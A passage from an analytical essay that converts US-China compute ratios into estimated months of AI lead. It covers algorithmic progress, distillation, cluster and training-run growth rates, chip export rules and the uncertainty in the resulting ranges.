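The follower can therefore have all the leader's methods and still be 18.4 months behind. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it gets the same efficiency the leader got when the leader's runs were that size.

In practice, some progress depends on scale and some comes with time whatever the size of the run. If a is the total log rate of algorithmic progress and s · g is the part that comes from growing compute, the lead is

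**T = (1 + s) · ln R / (g + a)**

If the yearly gain is 3x (a = 1.099) and half of that gain, measured in logarithms, comes from scale, then s · g = 0.549 and s = 0.549 / 1.504 = 0.365. A tenfold compute ratio then gives a lead of 1.365 × 2.303 / 2.603 = 1.208 years, or 14.5 months. Without the scale effect, an algorithm delay of about nine months would give the same lead.

The 88% from Gundlach and colleagues is too broad to use here because it covers all the gains from methods that depend on scale, including the part that small models also get. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a more suitable comparison, using figures from the first version of their paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms improved efficiency 21,400-fold along the path that compute actually took, but would have improved it only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a logarithmic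 scale, about half of the gain therefore came from growth in compute.

A small experiment from September 2026 gives a similar share. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Methods and data together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, which in logarithms is about 41% of the usual 3x. If scale explained all the rest, a tenfold ratio would be worth 15.2 months (arithmetic). Scale probably does not explain all the rest, because the experiment also left out model-written synthetic data and data from human experts. Its tests were also easy, and harder tests of coding or problem solving might have given a different rate.

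Half may not be the right share for the last year or two, the only years that affect the present lead. Forethought notes that nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the 2017 transformer. Progress at fixed compute since then would be much slower, which would bring the lead closer to 18 months. The compute savings from mixtures of experts may also depend on scale. Forethought cites one estimate of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another of 20x at 10²⁰, and in both studies the saving grows with compute.

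There is also good evidence that much recent progress does not need more compute. For example, gpt-oss-20b far outscored GPT-3 with about the same training compute. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the year before its essay with little growth in training compute, and it considers better data the more likely explanation. Patel and Han found that data accounted for more of the gain (12x) than model design did (3.7x). They suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room for poorer data. If so, some gains from data favour the follower.

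It is less clear whether the gains from reasoning training depend on model size. Forethought thinks the training probably works better in larger models, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, but it finds no conclusive evidence. The study by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and does not cover reasoning training. The raw formula therefore overstates the lag of a follower that keeps up with data and training methods, while the full effective compute formula probably understates the lag of one that trains much smaller models.

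Scale dependence may also affect the discovery of methods. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson describes research in which the improvements that help most at scale also required the most compute to find and test. A follower with little compute would then depend more on copying. But Forethought argues that such methods become obvious as compute grows, because even a poor version of the transformer would beat an LSTM in a large enough run. A follower that later reaches the leader's scale may therefore find these methods without a leak.

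### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation works in the follower's favour, because the follower benefits from compute that the leader has already spent. If this lets the follower reach a given capability with h times less training compute, the compute ratio that counts falls from R to R / h, and the formula becomes

**T = (ln R + a · d − ln h) / (g + a)**

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. If distillation gives the follower a threefold gain, the remaining ratio is 3.3, which is a lead of 5.6 months at 13.5x growth a year. A twofold gain leaves a lead of 7.4 months. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a threefold gain equals one year of algorithmic progress, so it would cancel a twelve-month delay in getting the leader's algorithms. With a six-month delay, the same gain would leave a lead of 8.1 months.

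The evidence for a gain of this size is mixed. When DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. This difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on the test. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth of the data, but distillation was only one part of its method, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit.

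Distillation also works less well as the follower's model gets smaller. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks.

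Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* discusses Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text a model reads and writes). That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

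Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. His main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes. The follower has to generate those attempts with its own model, which takes most of the compute in that stage. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mainly provides a starting point for this training, and that its effect is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics problems, on which American models are far ahead.

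Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and argues that cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. He says they could pay experts to write training examples, as American companies do, and that they use other companies' models mainly because it is much cheaper. He also points out that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples to start from, which worked but was less efficient. Beren works at Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, so he has an interest in the question.

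These arguments are more convincing about what a follower could do without distillation than about how much distillation saves now, since a method can be unnecessary and still reduce the compute needed several-fold. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would grow from six or seven months to 13 or 14 if it could not follow so closely. At 13.5x growth a year, that corresponds to a gain of about 4.6x (arithmetic), though this includes other ways of learning from the leader. If Lambert is right that the benefit is shrinking, h will fall towards 1 and the lead from a tenfold ratio will return towards 10.6 months.

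The formula also becomes unreliable when h is close to R. With a threefold ratio and a threefold gain, it gives a lead of zero, but the follower cannot train on a model's outputs before it has access to the model. Collecting the outputs and training on them takes more time. Lambert thinks the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out too early to have been trained on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. A leader can lengthen this delay by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers.

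The corrections for delay, scale and distillation are meant for rates that describe progress at the frontier, such as the usual 3x a year. A catch-up rate already includes the effects of scale and distillation. At MIRI's preferred rate of 20x a year, for example, subtracting a threefold gain from distillation would wrongly cut the lead implied by a tenfold compute ratio from 6.1 months to 3.2 (arithmetic). Subtracting distillation from a measured lag would also count it twice, since the follower's test scores already include everything it learned from the leader's models.

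## Which compute ratio belongs in the formula

When someone says that the United States has ten times China's compute, they may mean the chips in each country, the chips each country will add this year, or each country's largest cluster or training run. These ratios can differ several-fold on the same date. The quantities behind them also grow at different rates, so each ratio needs its own growth rate in the formula.

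### Clusters and training runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 AI supercomputers, which are large clusters of AI chips on a single site. It fits a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The speed of these clusters grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to early 2025 (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x), about half from more chips and half from better ones. At that rate, a tenfold ratio between clusters equals 30.2 months of lead, compared with 18.4 months for a tenfold ratio between training runs at a growth rate of 4.5x a year.

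Both figures can be true of the same two developers. The compute in a training run is the speed of the hardware multiplied by the length of the run, and the largest runs grew 1.4x longer each year. Developers also moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which chips process faster but less precisely. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the speed of the leading company-owned clusters grew 3.0x a year, measured in each chip's fastest format. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2x a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of training compute since 2018.

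Suppose the follower's cluster is a tenth the size of the leader's. It is then about as fast as the leader's was 30 months ago, but the follower can still use today's number formats and train for as long as developers do today, which is about 2.3 times as long as they did then (arithmetic). If both sides train for the same time and use the same share of their clusters, their training runs also differ tenfold. The follower's run is then as large as the leader's was 18 months ago. Estimating how old the follower's models are therefore requires the ratio between training runs, even if the only published figures are for clusters.

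The ratio of training compute can differ greatly from the ratio of hardware. If a follower trains for twice as long as the leader, a tenfold hardware ratio becomes a fivefold compute ratio, and the lead falls to 12.8 months. The share of the cluster in use could matter even more. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. If a leader used only a tenth of its cluster for a run, a follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware could match that run by using its whole cluster. The comparison between clusters and runs is rough, because the largest cluster and the largest run in a given year may belong to different companies, and the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

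According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is a ratio of about 14, which works out to about 35 months at the growth rate of clusters and 21 months at the growth rate of training runs. The longer figure is plausible as the Huawei cluster's lag, since xAI's original Colossus already had 200,000 H100s and similar chips in March 2025, 20 months before Epoch AI published its estimate. A larger Chinese cluster elsewhere would shorten the lag.

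### Chip stocks, chip sales and developers' totals

The stock of chips in a country grows more slowly than the largest training run. In a November 2026 estimate, Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the world's 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6x over a year. No separate rate exists for the American stock, but the world rate is a fair substitute because the United States has about three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of quarterly chip sales now grows 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

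A developer's total compute can grow much faster than the world's stock. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a rise from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years, or 4.1x a year.

The table gives the lead for a tenfold ratio in each quantity. The months are arithmetic.

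| Quantity | Growth per year | Months for a tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4.5x | 18.4 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1x | 19.5 |
| Leading company-owned clusters | 2.7x | 27.8 |
| World stock of AI chips | 2.6x | 28.9 |
| Leading clusters of all owners | 2.5x | 30.2 |
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 30.2 |

Research compute is missing from the table because nobody has published a growth rate for it. OpenAI's research compute probably grew more slowly than its total compute in 2025, because the share used for research and training fell from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025.

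### How little research compute goes into final training runs

Developers use most of their compute for something other than training the models they release, even excluding the compute that serves customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of training their released models. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

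These shares change the compute ratio. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the 12 months ending in September 2025. The ratio of OpenAI's spending to MiniMax's is 35 for all research compute and 15 for final training runs. At 4.5x growth a year, the first ratio equals 28.5 months of lead and the second 21.6. For Z.ai, which spent $216 million over a similar period, the calculated ratio falls from 23 to 18.

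Followers might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. They also measured spending rather than operations, and research probably gets fewer operations per dollar than final runs, because chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs. Final runs may therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

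Research compute still affects the lead, because a follower with little of it may get new methods later, which increases the algorithm delay d. Using the ratio of research compute as R would count compute spent on experiments as if it had trained the final model.

### From a national advantage to a lead between projects

A country with few chips can still train a large model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment, since a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product. It puts the American share of compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4, and argues that China's shortage limits how many of its companies can be at the frontier and how widely they can deploy their models. It expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 despite the compute gap.

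The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on the same distinction. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five, and expects those shares to last through 2027. Each country's chips are split among companies. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%, so the ratios of Google and OpenAI to DeepSeek were at least as large as the national one.

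The forecast then assumes that China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's compute into a single national project. American compute stays scattered, but the largest American project grows to 15% or 20% of the world total. The ratio between the two projects is therefore only 1.5 to 2. That ratio equals a lead of 3.2 to 5.5 months at 4.5x growth a year, and 1.9 to 3.2 months at 13.5x (arithmetic).

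AI Futures Project's forecast of three to six months is close to the result at the raw rate, but the group does not present it as a result of this formula, and the match may be a coincidence. In its scenario, China also steals algorithmic secrets and finished models, which the raw formula does not include. The group's view that algorithms leak quickly would favour the faster rate, which gives a shorter lead than it forecasts.

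The assumption about pooling matters more here than the choice of growth rate. If the United States also put two-thirds of its chips into one project, the ratio would return to five, which converts to a lead of 12.8 months at the raw rate and 7.4 at the effective rate. If China did not pool its chips and its leading developer stayed at 1%, the ratio would be 15 to 20, which works out to 22 to 24 months at the raw rate. AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because under them China centralises quickly and the United States hardly at all.

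### Chips added in a single year

Debates about export controls often use a ratio of new chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, October 2025) estimates how many chips each country would acquire in 2026 under different policies. It projects that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumes that the United States keeps 75% of the American chips not sold to China. Without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would therefore acquire the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, 31 times as many as China.

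Even a small amount of smuggling would lower the ratio substantially. If China smuggled in another 4% of American production, its new chips would rise from 167,000 to about 443,000 B300-equivalents, and the ratio would fall to between 11.2x and 11.7x. At the raw rate, that would shorten the converted lead by about eight months (own calculation).

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the exercise in December for the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. The table converts the paper's main results into months by arithmetic, using both growth rates.

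| Chips added in 2026 | American advantage | Months at 4.5x a year | Months at 13.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling, 8-bit | 21x | 24 | 14 |
| No exports or smuggling, 4-bit where possible | 49x | 31 | 18 |
| Unrestricted H200 exports, high end | 6.7x | 15 | 9 |
| Unrestricted H200 exports, low end | 1.2x | 1.5 | 1 |

The low end is 1.2x in IFP's summary and 1.3x in its main text, a difference of less than a month.

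The first two rows describe the same chips. Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while the H200 and Huawei's chips cannot calculate in 4-bit at all. IFP treats about 70% of new American compute as able to benefit from 4-bit calculation. Tripling the speed of that share would raise the total about 2.4-fold, which roughly accounts for the jump from 21x to 49x. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit therefore adds seven months to the converted lead at the raw rate and four months at the effective rate.

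When IFP wrote, the 8-bit figure was better for training. Industry experts told IFP that developers were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed to train models, and that it was unclear whether they would learn to. The choice of number format also affects estimates of existing chips. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected up to March 2025, American clusters had 4.8 times the computing power of Chinese ones in 16-bit operations, but 7.7 times as much when each chip ran in its fastest format (arithmetic).

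The table applies growth rates for training runs to ratios of a year's chip supply, so its months should not be read as a lead in models. At the 2.5x annual growth rate of chip sales, ratios of 21x to 49x convert to 40 to 51 months, or roughly 35 to 41 months after allowing for the faster growth of 2023 (arithmetic). These figures estimate how long ago the United States was adding chips as slowly as China would in 2026, but they are little guide to the models either country can train.

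Developers train on the chips they already have as well as on new ones. Suppose the United States began 2026 with ten times China's stock and its own stock grew 2.6x during the year. If it added 21 times as many chips as China, the ratio between the stocks would rise from 10 to about 15 by December. With unrestricted H200 exports, IFP's 8-bit range for the US advantage in new chips is 4.0x to 1.3x. By the same arithmetic, the stock ratio would fall to between 5 and 2. New chips have a large effect because a stock that grows 2.6x a year consists mostly of chips less than a year old. But chips that arrive in December are too late to train that year's models, and developers will use many of the others to serve customers.

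A country's companies also have to share its new chips. In The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, the former White House official Saif Khan says that the export rule of January 2026 would allow about two million advanced chips into China, as much compute as a typical American frontier company owns. A single Chinese developer with all of them would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but if ten developers shared them equally, each would have had about a ninth of OpenAI's compute from those chips (arithmetic).

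Exports can also lower the American side of the ratio. In a later article, IFP argues that when manufacturing capacity is short, the United States loses more computing power than China gains from every exported H200, because the same capacity could have produced newer chips.

### The US-China ratio and the export rules in late 2026

The latest estimates of the national ratio run from about 7 to 14, depending on which chips they include. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, which gives a ratio of about 7. The ratio is about 14 when measured by ownership. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

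The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share to about 8% and lower the ratio to about nine (author's calculation).

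If the largest training runs also differed by a factor of 7 to 14, the lead would be 16 to 21 months at the raw rate and 9 to 12 months at the effective rate. Whether they do depends on how each country divides its chips, and there is little sign so far of the pooling that AI Futures Project expected. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and that several large internet companies had each recently obtained about 10,000 H200s.

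Some proposals would write a compute ratio into the export rules. The January 2026 rule allows H200 sales to China of up to half the number shipped to American customers. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) calls that limit too generous and proposes keeping total American compute at about eight or nine times China's. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever that ratio falls below ten.

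The difference between a minimum of eight and a minimum of ten amounts to less than two months at the raw rate. AI Frontiers puts the present ratio between 9 and 12, a range that amounts to 2.3 months at that rate (arithmetic), so officials might be unable to tell which of the two minimums China had reached. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone range from 200,000 AI chips to about 800,000.

IFP's lowest ratios are for a scenario with unrestricted exports, which did not happen in 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred. Beijing has also restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce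 less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

A day before Nvidia's announcement, the US Commerce Department released a rule on renting AI chips abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. If the rule works, Chinese developers will depend more on chips inside China, so the ratio between national chip stocks will become a better guide to what they can use.

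Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter mainland China. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so these chips would add about 30% to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. If they increased the largest Chinese training run by the same proportion, they would shorten the American lead by about two months at the raw rate and a little over one month at the effective rate (arithmetic).

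## How far the estimate moves with each assumption

People who agree on a compute ratio can still convert it into very different numbers of months. The table calculates the months for four ratios using the formula T = ln R / (g + a). The first three rows leave out algorithmic progress, and the others add it to compute growth of 4.5x a year.

| Growth per year | Assumption behind the rate | 2x ratio | 5x ratio | 10x ratio | 30x ratio |
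|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Compute only, low end | 6.0 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 29.4 |
| 4.5x | Compute only, middle | 5.5 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 27.1 |
| 5x | Compute only, high end | 5.2 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 25.4 |
| 13.5x | Algorithms improve 3x | 3.2 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| 27x | Algorithms improve 6x | 2.5 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| 72x | Catch-up progress of 16x | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 270x | Catch-up progress of 60x | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

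The 4x to 5x range for compute comes from Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues estimated the 3x from language model losses in 2024 and the 6x from benchmark scores in 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16x and a weighted average of 60x, both for the most efficient followers. The compute-only rows also apply to a follower whose algorithms are as old as its compute budget.

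At the rate of 10x a year in *From AGI to ASI*, the lead in years is the base-10 logarithm of the compute ratio, so a thirtyfold ratio gives a lead of about a year and a half.

### Which assumptions matter most

The lead is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor. Assuming that compute grows 5x a year instead of 4x shortens the lead by 14%, because ln 4 / ln 5 is 0.86. Adding algorithmic progress of 3x a year to compute growth of 4.5x shortens it by 42%. These percentages are the same for every compute ratio, but the reduction in months grows with the ratio. Including algorithmic progress shortens the lead by 2.3 months at a ratio of 2, 7.8 months at a ratio of 10 and 11.5 months at a ratio of 30.

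For small changes in either rate, the formula gives

change in T / T ≈ −(change in g + a) / (g + a)

The same percentage error in the growth factor changes the lead less when total growth is fast. If the true growth factor is 10% higher than assumed, the lead is 6% shorter when the assumed growth is 4.5x a year and 3.5% shorter when it is 13.5x.

For the same reason, each further doubling of the algorithmic rate has a smaller effect. With a tenfold ratio and compute growth of 4.5x a year, going from no algorithmic progress to 2x a year shortens the lead by 5.8 months. Going from 3x to 6x shortens it by 2.2 months, and going from 30x to 60x by 0.7. The disagreement between 16x and 60x changes the lead by only 1.5 months, while a disagreement between 1.5x and 3x would change it by 3.9. Ruling out slow algorithmic progress would therefore narrow the estimate more than settling which of the fast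 rates is right.

Doubling the compute ratio adds ln 2 / (g + a) years to the lead, whatever the ratio was before. That is 5.5 months at 4.5x growth and 3.2 months at 13.5x. For a tenfold ratio at 13.5x growth, overstating the ratio by a factor of two has about the same effect as using an algorithmic rate of 1.6x when the true rate is 3x. At a ratio of 30, doubling the ratio still adds 3.2 months at 13.5x growth, while using the raw growth rate instead of the effective rate adds 11.5. Better counts of chips and training runs are therefore most useful when the two sides are close, and work on the growth rate is more useful when they are far apart.

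Algorithmic progress also reduces the effect of a compute slowdown on the estimate. Epoch AI thinks training runs could stop getting 1.4x longer each year around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If that happened and nothing replaced that growth, compute growth would fall from 4.5x a year to about 3.2x. A tenfold compute ratio would eventually be worth 23.7 months instead of 18.4 counting compute growth alone, or 12.2 months instead of 10.6 if algorithms also improved 3x a year (arithmetic).

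### A range for a tenfold ratio

The simplest way to get a range is to use the extreme values of each input. For compute growth, these are 4x and 5x a year. For algorithms, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for each doubling of efficiency, or log rates of 1.85 and 0.58.

- With the slowest rates, the lead is 2.303 / (1.386 + 0.582) = 1.17 years, or 14.0 months.
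- With the fastest rates, it is 2.303 / (1.609 + 1.848) = 0.67 years, or 8.0 months.

The central values, 4.5x for compute and a doubling every 8.4 months for algorithms, give 11.1 months.

The range of 8 to 14 months is wider than a 95% range. Suppose that 4x to 5x is also a 95% interval, although Epoch AI presents it as a recommended range without a confidence level. Each rate then has a 2.5% chance of being below its low end. If the errors are independent, the chance that both rates are that low is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. One rate alone could also fall far enough below its interval to push the lead past 14 months, so the chance of a lead above 14 months is higher than one in 1,600, but still well below 2.5%.

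Independent errors combine by their squares. Write Δg and Δa for the distances from the central log rates to the ends of their intervals. The distance for the sum is approximately

Δ = √(Δg² + Δa²)

On the slow side, Δg is 0.118 and Δa is 0.409, so Δ is 0.425. On the fast side, Δg is 0.105 and Δa is 0.858, so Δ is 0.865. The central value of g + a is 2.494, so the lead is 13.4 months on the slow side, where the sum is 2.07, and 8.2 months on the fast side, where it is 3.36 (arithmetic).

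This is only slightly narrower than 8 to 14 months, because algorithms account for about 97% of the variance in total growth. When one source of uncertainty dominates, the method of combining errors makes little difference. The two methods differ more if the compute ratio is also uncertain. If its 95% confidence interval is 5 to 20, combining all three extremes gives 5.6 to 18.3 months, while combining the errors by their squares gives about 7 to 15.

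Intervals also need to be at the same confidence level to be combined. Epoch AI currently estimates that compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If the logarithm of the growth rate is normally distributed, its 95% interval is about 19% wider than its 90% interval. Combining the wider interval with the 95% interval for algorithms from 2024 gives a lead of about 8 to 13 months for a tenfold compute ratio (calculated here).

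#### Simulating the lead

A simulation uses repeated random draws instead of the error formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* runs one for a related problem, whether AI systems doing AI research could keep speeding up progress without additional compute. It draws six inputs independently 200,000 times and counts how often the conditions for that acceleration hold.

A simulation of the lead needs only two random inputs:

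1. Draw g from a normal distribution with 95% of its values between ln 4 and ln 5.
2. Draw a from a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal) with 95% of its values between 0.58 and 1.85.
3. Compute 12 · ln 10 / (g + a) and repeat many times.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The estimate assumes that the two rates are independent, that both stayed constant over the period, that the ratio is exactly 10, and that the follower has the leader's algorithms. A log-normal distribution suits *a* because the 2024 interval extends further above its central value than below it. The calculated median is 10.9 months, and the 95% range is 8.2 to 13.4 months, the same as the range from the error formula.

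The percentiles are only as reliable as the assumed distributions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the conditions for an acceleration hold in 49% of draws, but notes that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the distributions were chosen to span the published evidence.

Its method of combining studies shows how a simulated range can be too narrow. The paper pools four estimates of the yearly log rate of efficiency progress: 1.17 from the prices of running models, 0.99 from language-model training, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from methods whose benefit does not depend on scale. The first gets half the weight and the others a sixth each. The pooled rate is 0.92, with a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02, which converts a tenfold compute ratio into 11.4 months, or 7.8 to 14.4 across the range (arithmetic). But that range reflects only the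 uncertainty within each study, not the disagreement between them. The estimate of 0.09 alone would give 17.3 months, far outside the range, even though it received a sixth of the weight. The pool also mixes the cost of running models with the cost of training them, which suits the paper's purpose better than it suits a comparison of training runs.

#### When the errors are not independent

Errors in the two growth rates probably cancel in part when the rates are added, because a study that credits too much progress to compute will credit too little to algorithms. If the errors offset each other as far as possible, the range for a tenfold ratio narrows to 8.5–12.5 months.

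Compute growth and algorithmic progress could also move together. If some methods save more compute in larger training runs, faster compute growth also speeds up measured algorithmic progress. In the extreme case, where the two rates always rise and fall together, 8 to 14 months is the correct 95% range after all (arithmetic).

An analyst can avoid the problem by estimating total growth directly, without separating the contributions of compute and algorithms. In the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, each unit of natural-log compute adds 0.168 units of capability, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.387 units. Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, a gain of 0.387 units takes 8.4 months, or 6.9 to 10.3 months across the interval.

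The result matches the table's row for 27x, but this is not independent support because both use the same data and the same value of 0.168. That value is also uncertain. Meta's Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and its Llama 2 models give 0.20, which puts the lead in a range of 6.0 to 10.0 months.

The choice of period changes the estimate even more. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. A tenfold compute ratio is worth 13.2 months at the older pace and 6.7 at the newer one (arithmetic). For a lead of less than a year in late 2026, the newer pace applies if the acceleration is real. When the researchers tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

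#### Uncertainty about the equation itself

A confidence interval usually assumes that the researchers chose the right equation. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues also combined the results of their ten best-performing equations. The median doubling time was 7.8 months, close to the 8.4 from their preferred equation, but the 95% interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. If compute grows 4.5x a year, a tenfold ratio equals 3.9 months of lead at the low end of that interval and 14.0 at the high end, compared with 8.2 and 13.2 for the preferred equation alone (calculated here).

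The long end of the estimate hardly moves, because compute growth limits how long the lead can be, so most of the added uncertainty is on the short side. A symmetric range such as "11 months, plus or minus 3" hides this. The estimate is skewed the same way with a different study of algorithmic progress, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses for one of its inputs. That study's log rate of 1.27 a year works out to a lead of 10.0 months, and its 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61 works out to a range of 5.4 to 12.7 months.

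### What stays the same at every growth rate

Under either simple formula, the growth rate cancels from the proportion between two leads:

**T(R₁) / T(R₂) = ln R₁ / ln R₂**

A hundredfold ratio always converts to twice as many months as a tenfold one, because 100 is 10 squared. In every row of the table, a thirtyfold ratio converts to 1.48 times as many months as a tenfold one, apart from rounding.

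People who disagree about growth rates can therefore still agree on what share of its lead the leader would lose under a policy. If chip sales cut the ratio from 10 to 5, the leader loses 30% of its lead, whether the lead falls from 18.4 months to 12.8 or from 4.9 to 3.4. Alexander's fall from 10 to 9.8 works out to a loss of 0.9%. They would still disagree about whether the 30% is five and a half months or one and a half. That difference matters if the leader needs some fixed amount of time, for example to test a model before releasing it.

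The result also holds if the follower's algorithm delay grows in proportion to the lead. For example, if the follower's algorithms are always half as old as the level it has reached, then d = T / 2 and the lead is ln R / (g + a / 2), where ln R is still the only term in the numerator.

#### Why a fixed delay breaks the proportion

If algorithmic improvements reach the follower after a fixed delay d, the formula gains a constant and becomes T = (ln R + a · d) / (g + a). When algorithms improve 3x a year and the delay is six months, this adds 2.5 months to the lead at every compute ratio. A tenfold ratio then gives a lead of 13.1 months and a hundredfold ratio gives 23.8 months, which is 1.8 times as long instead of twice as long. The multiple now depends on how fast algorithms improve, and falls to 1.7 if they improve 10x a year (arithmetic).

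The 2.5-month delay matters most when the compute ratio is small. At a ratio of 2, it raises the lead from 3.2 months to 5.7, and with equal compute the follower is still 2.5 months behind. At a ratio of 30, it raises the lead by only 16% (arithmetic).

A fixed delay changes the proportion between two leads but not the difference between them. Cutting the ratio from 10 to 5 shortens the lead by 3.2 months at 13.5x growth, with or without the delay. That is 30% of the lead without a delay and 24% with a six-month delay. A policymaker who is unsure about the delay can therefore rely more on the estimate of months lost than on the percentage of the lead lost.

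A fixed delay also makes the lead less sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. For a small change in a,

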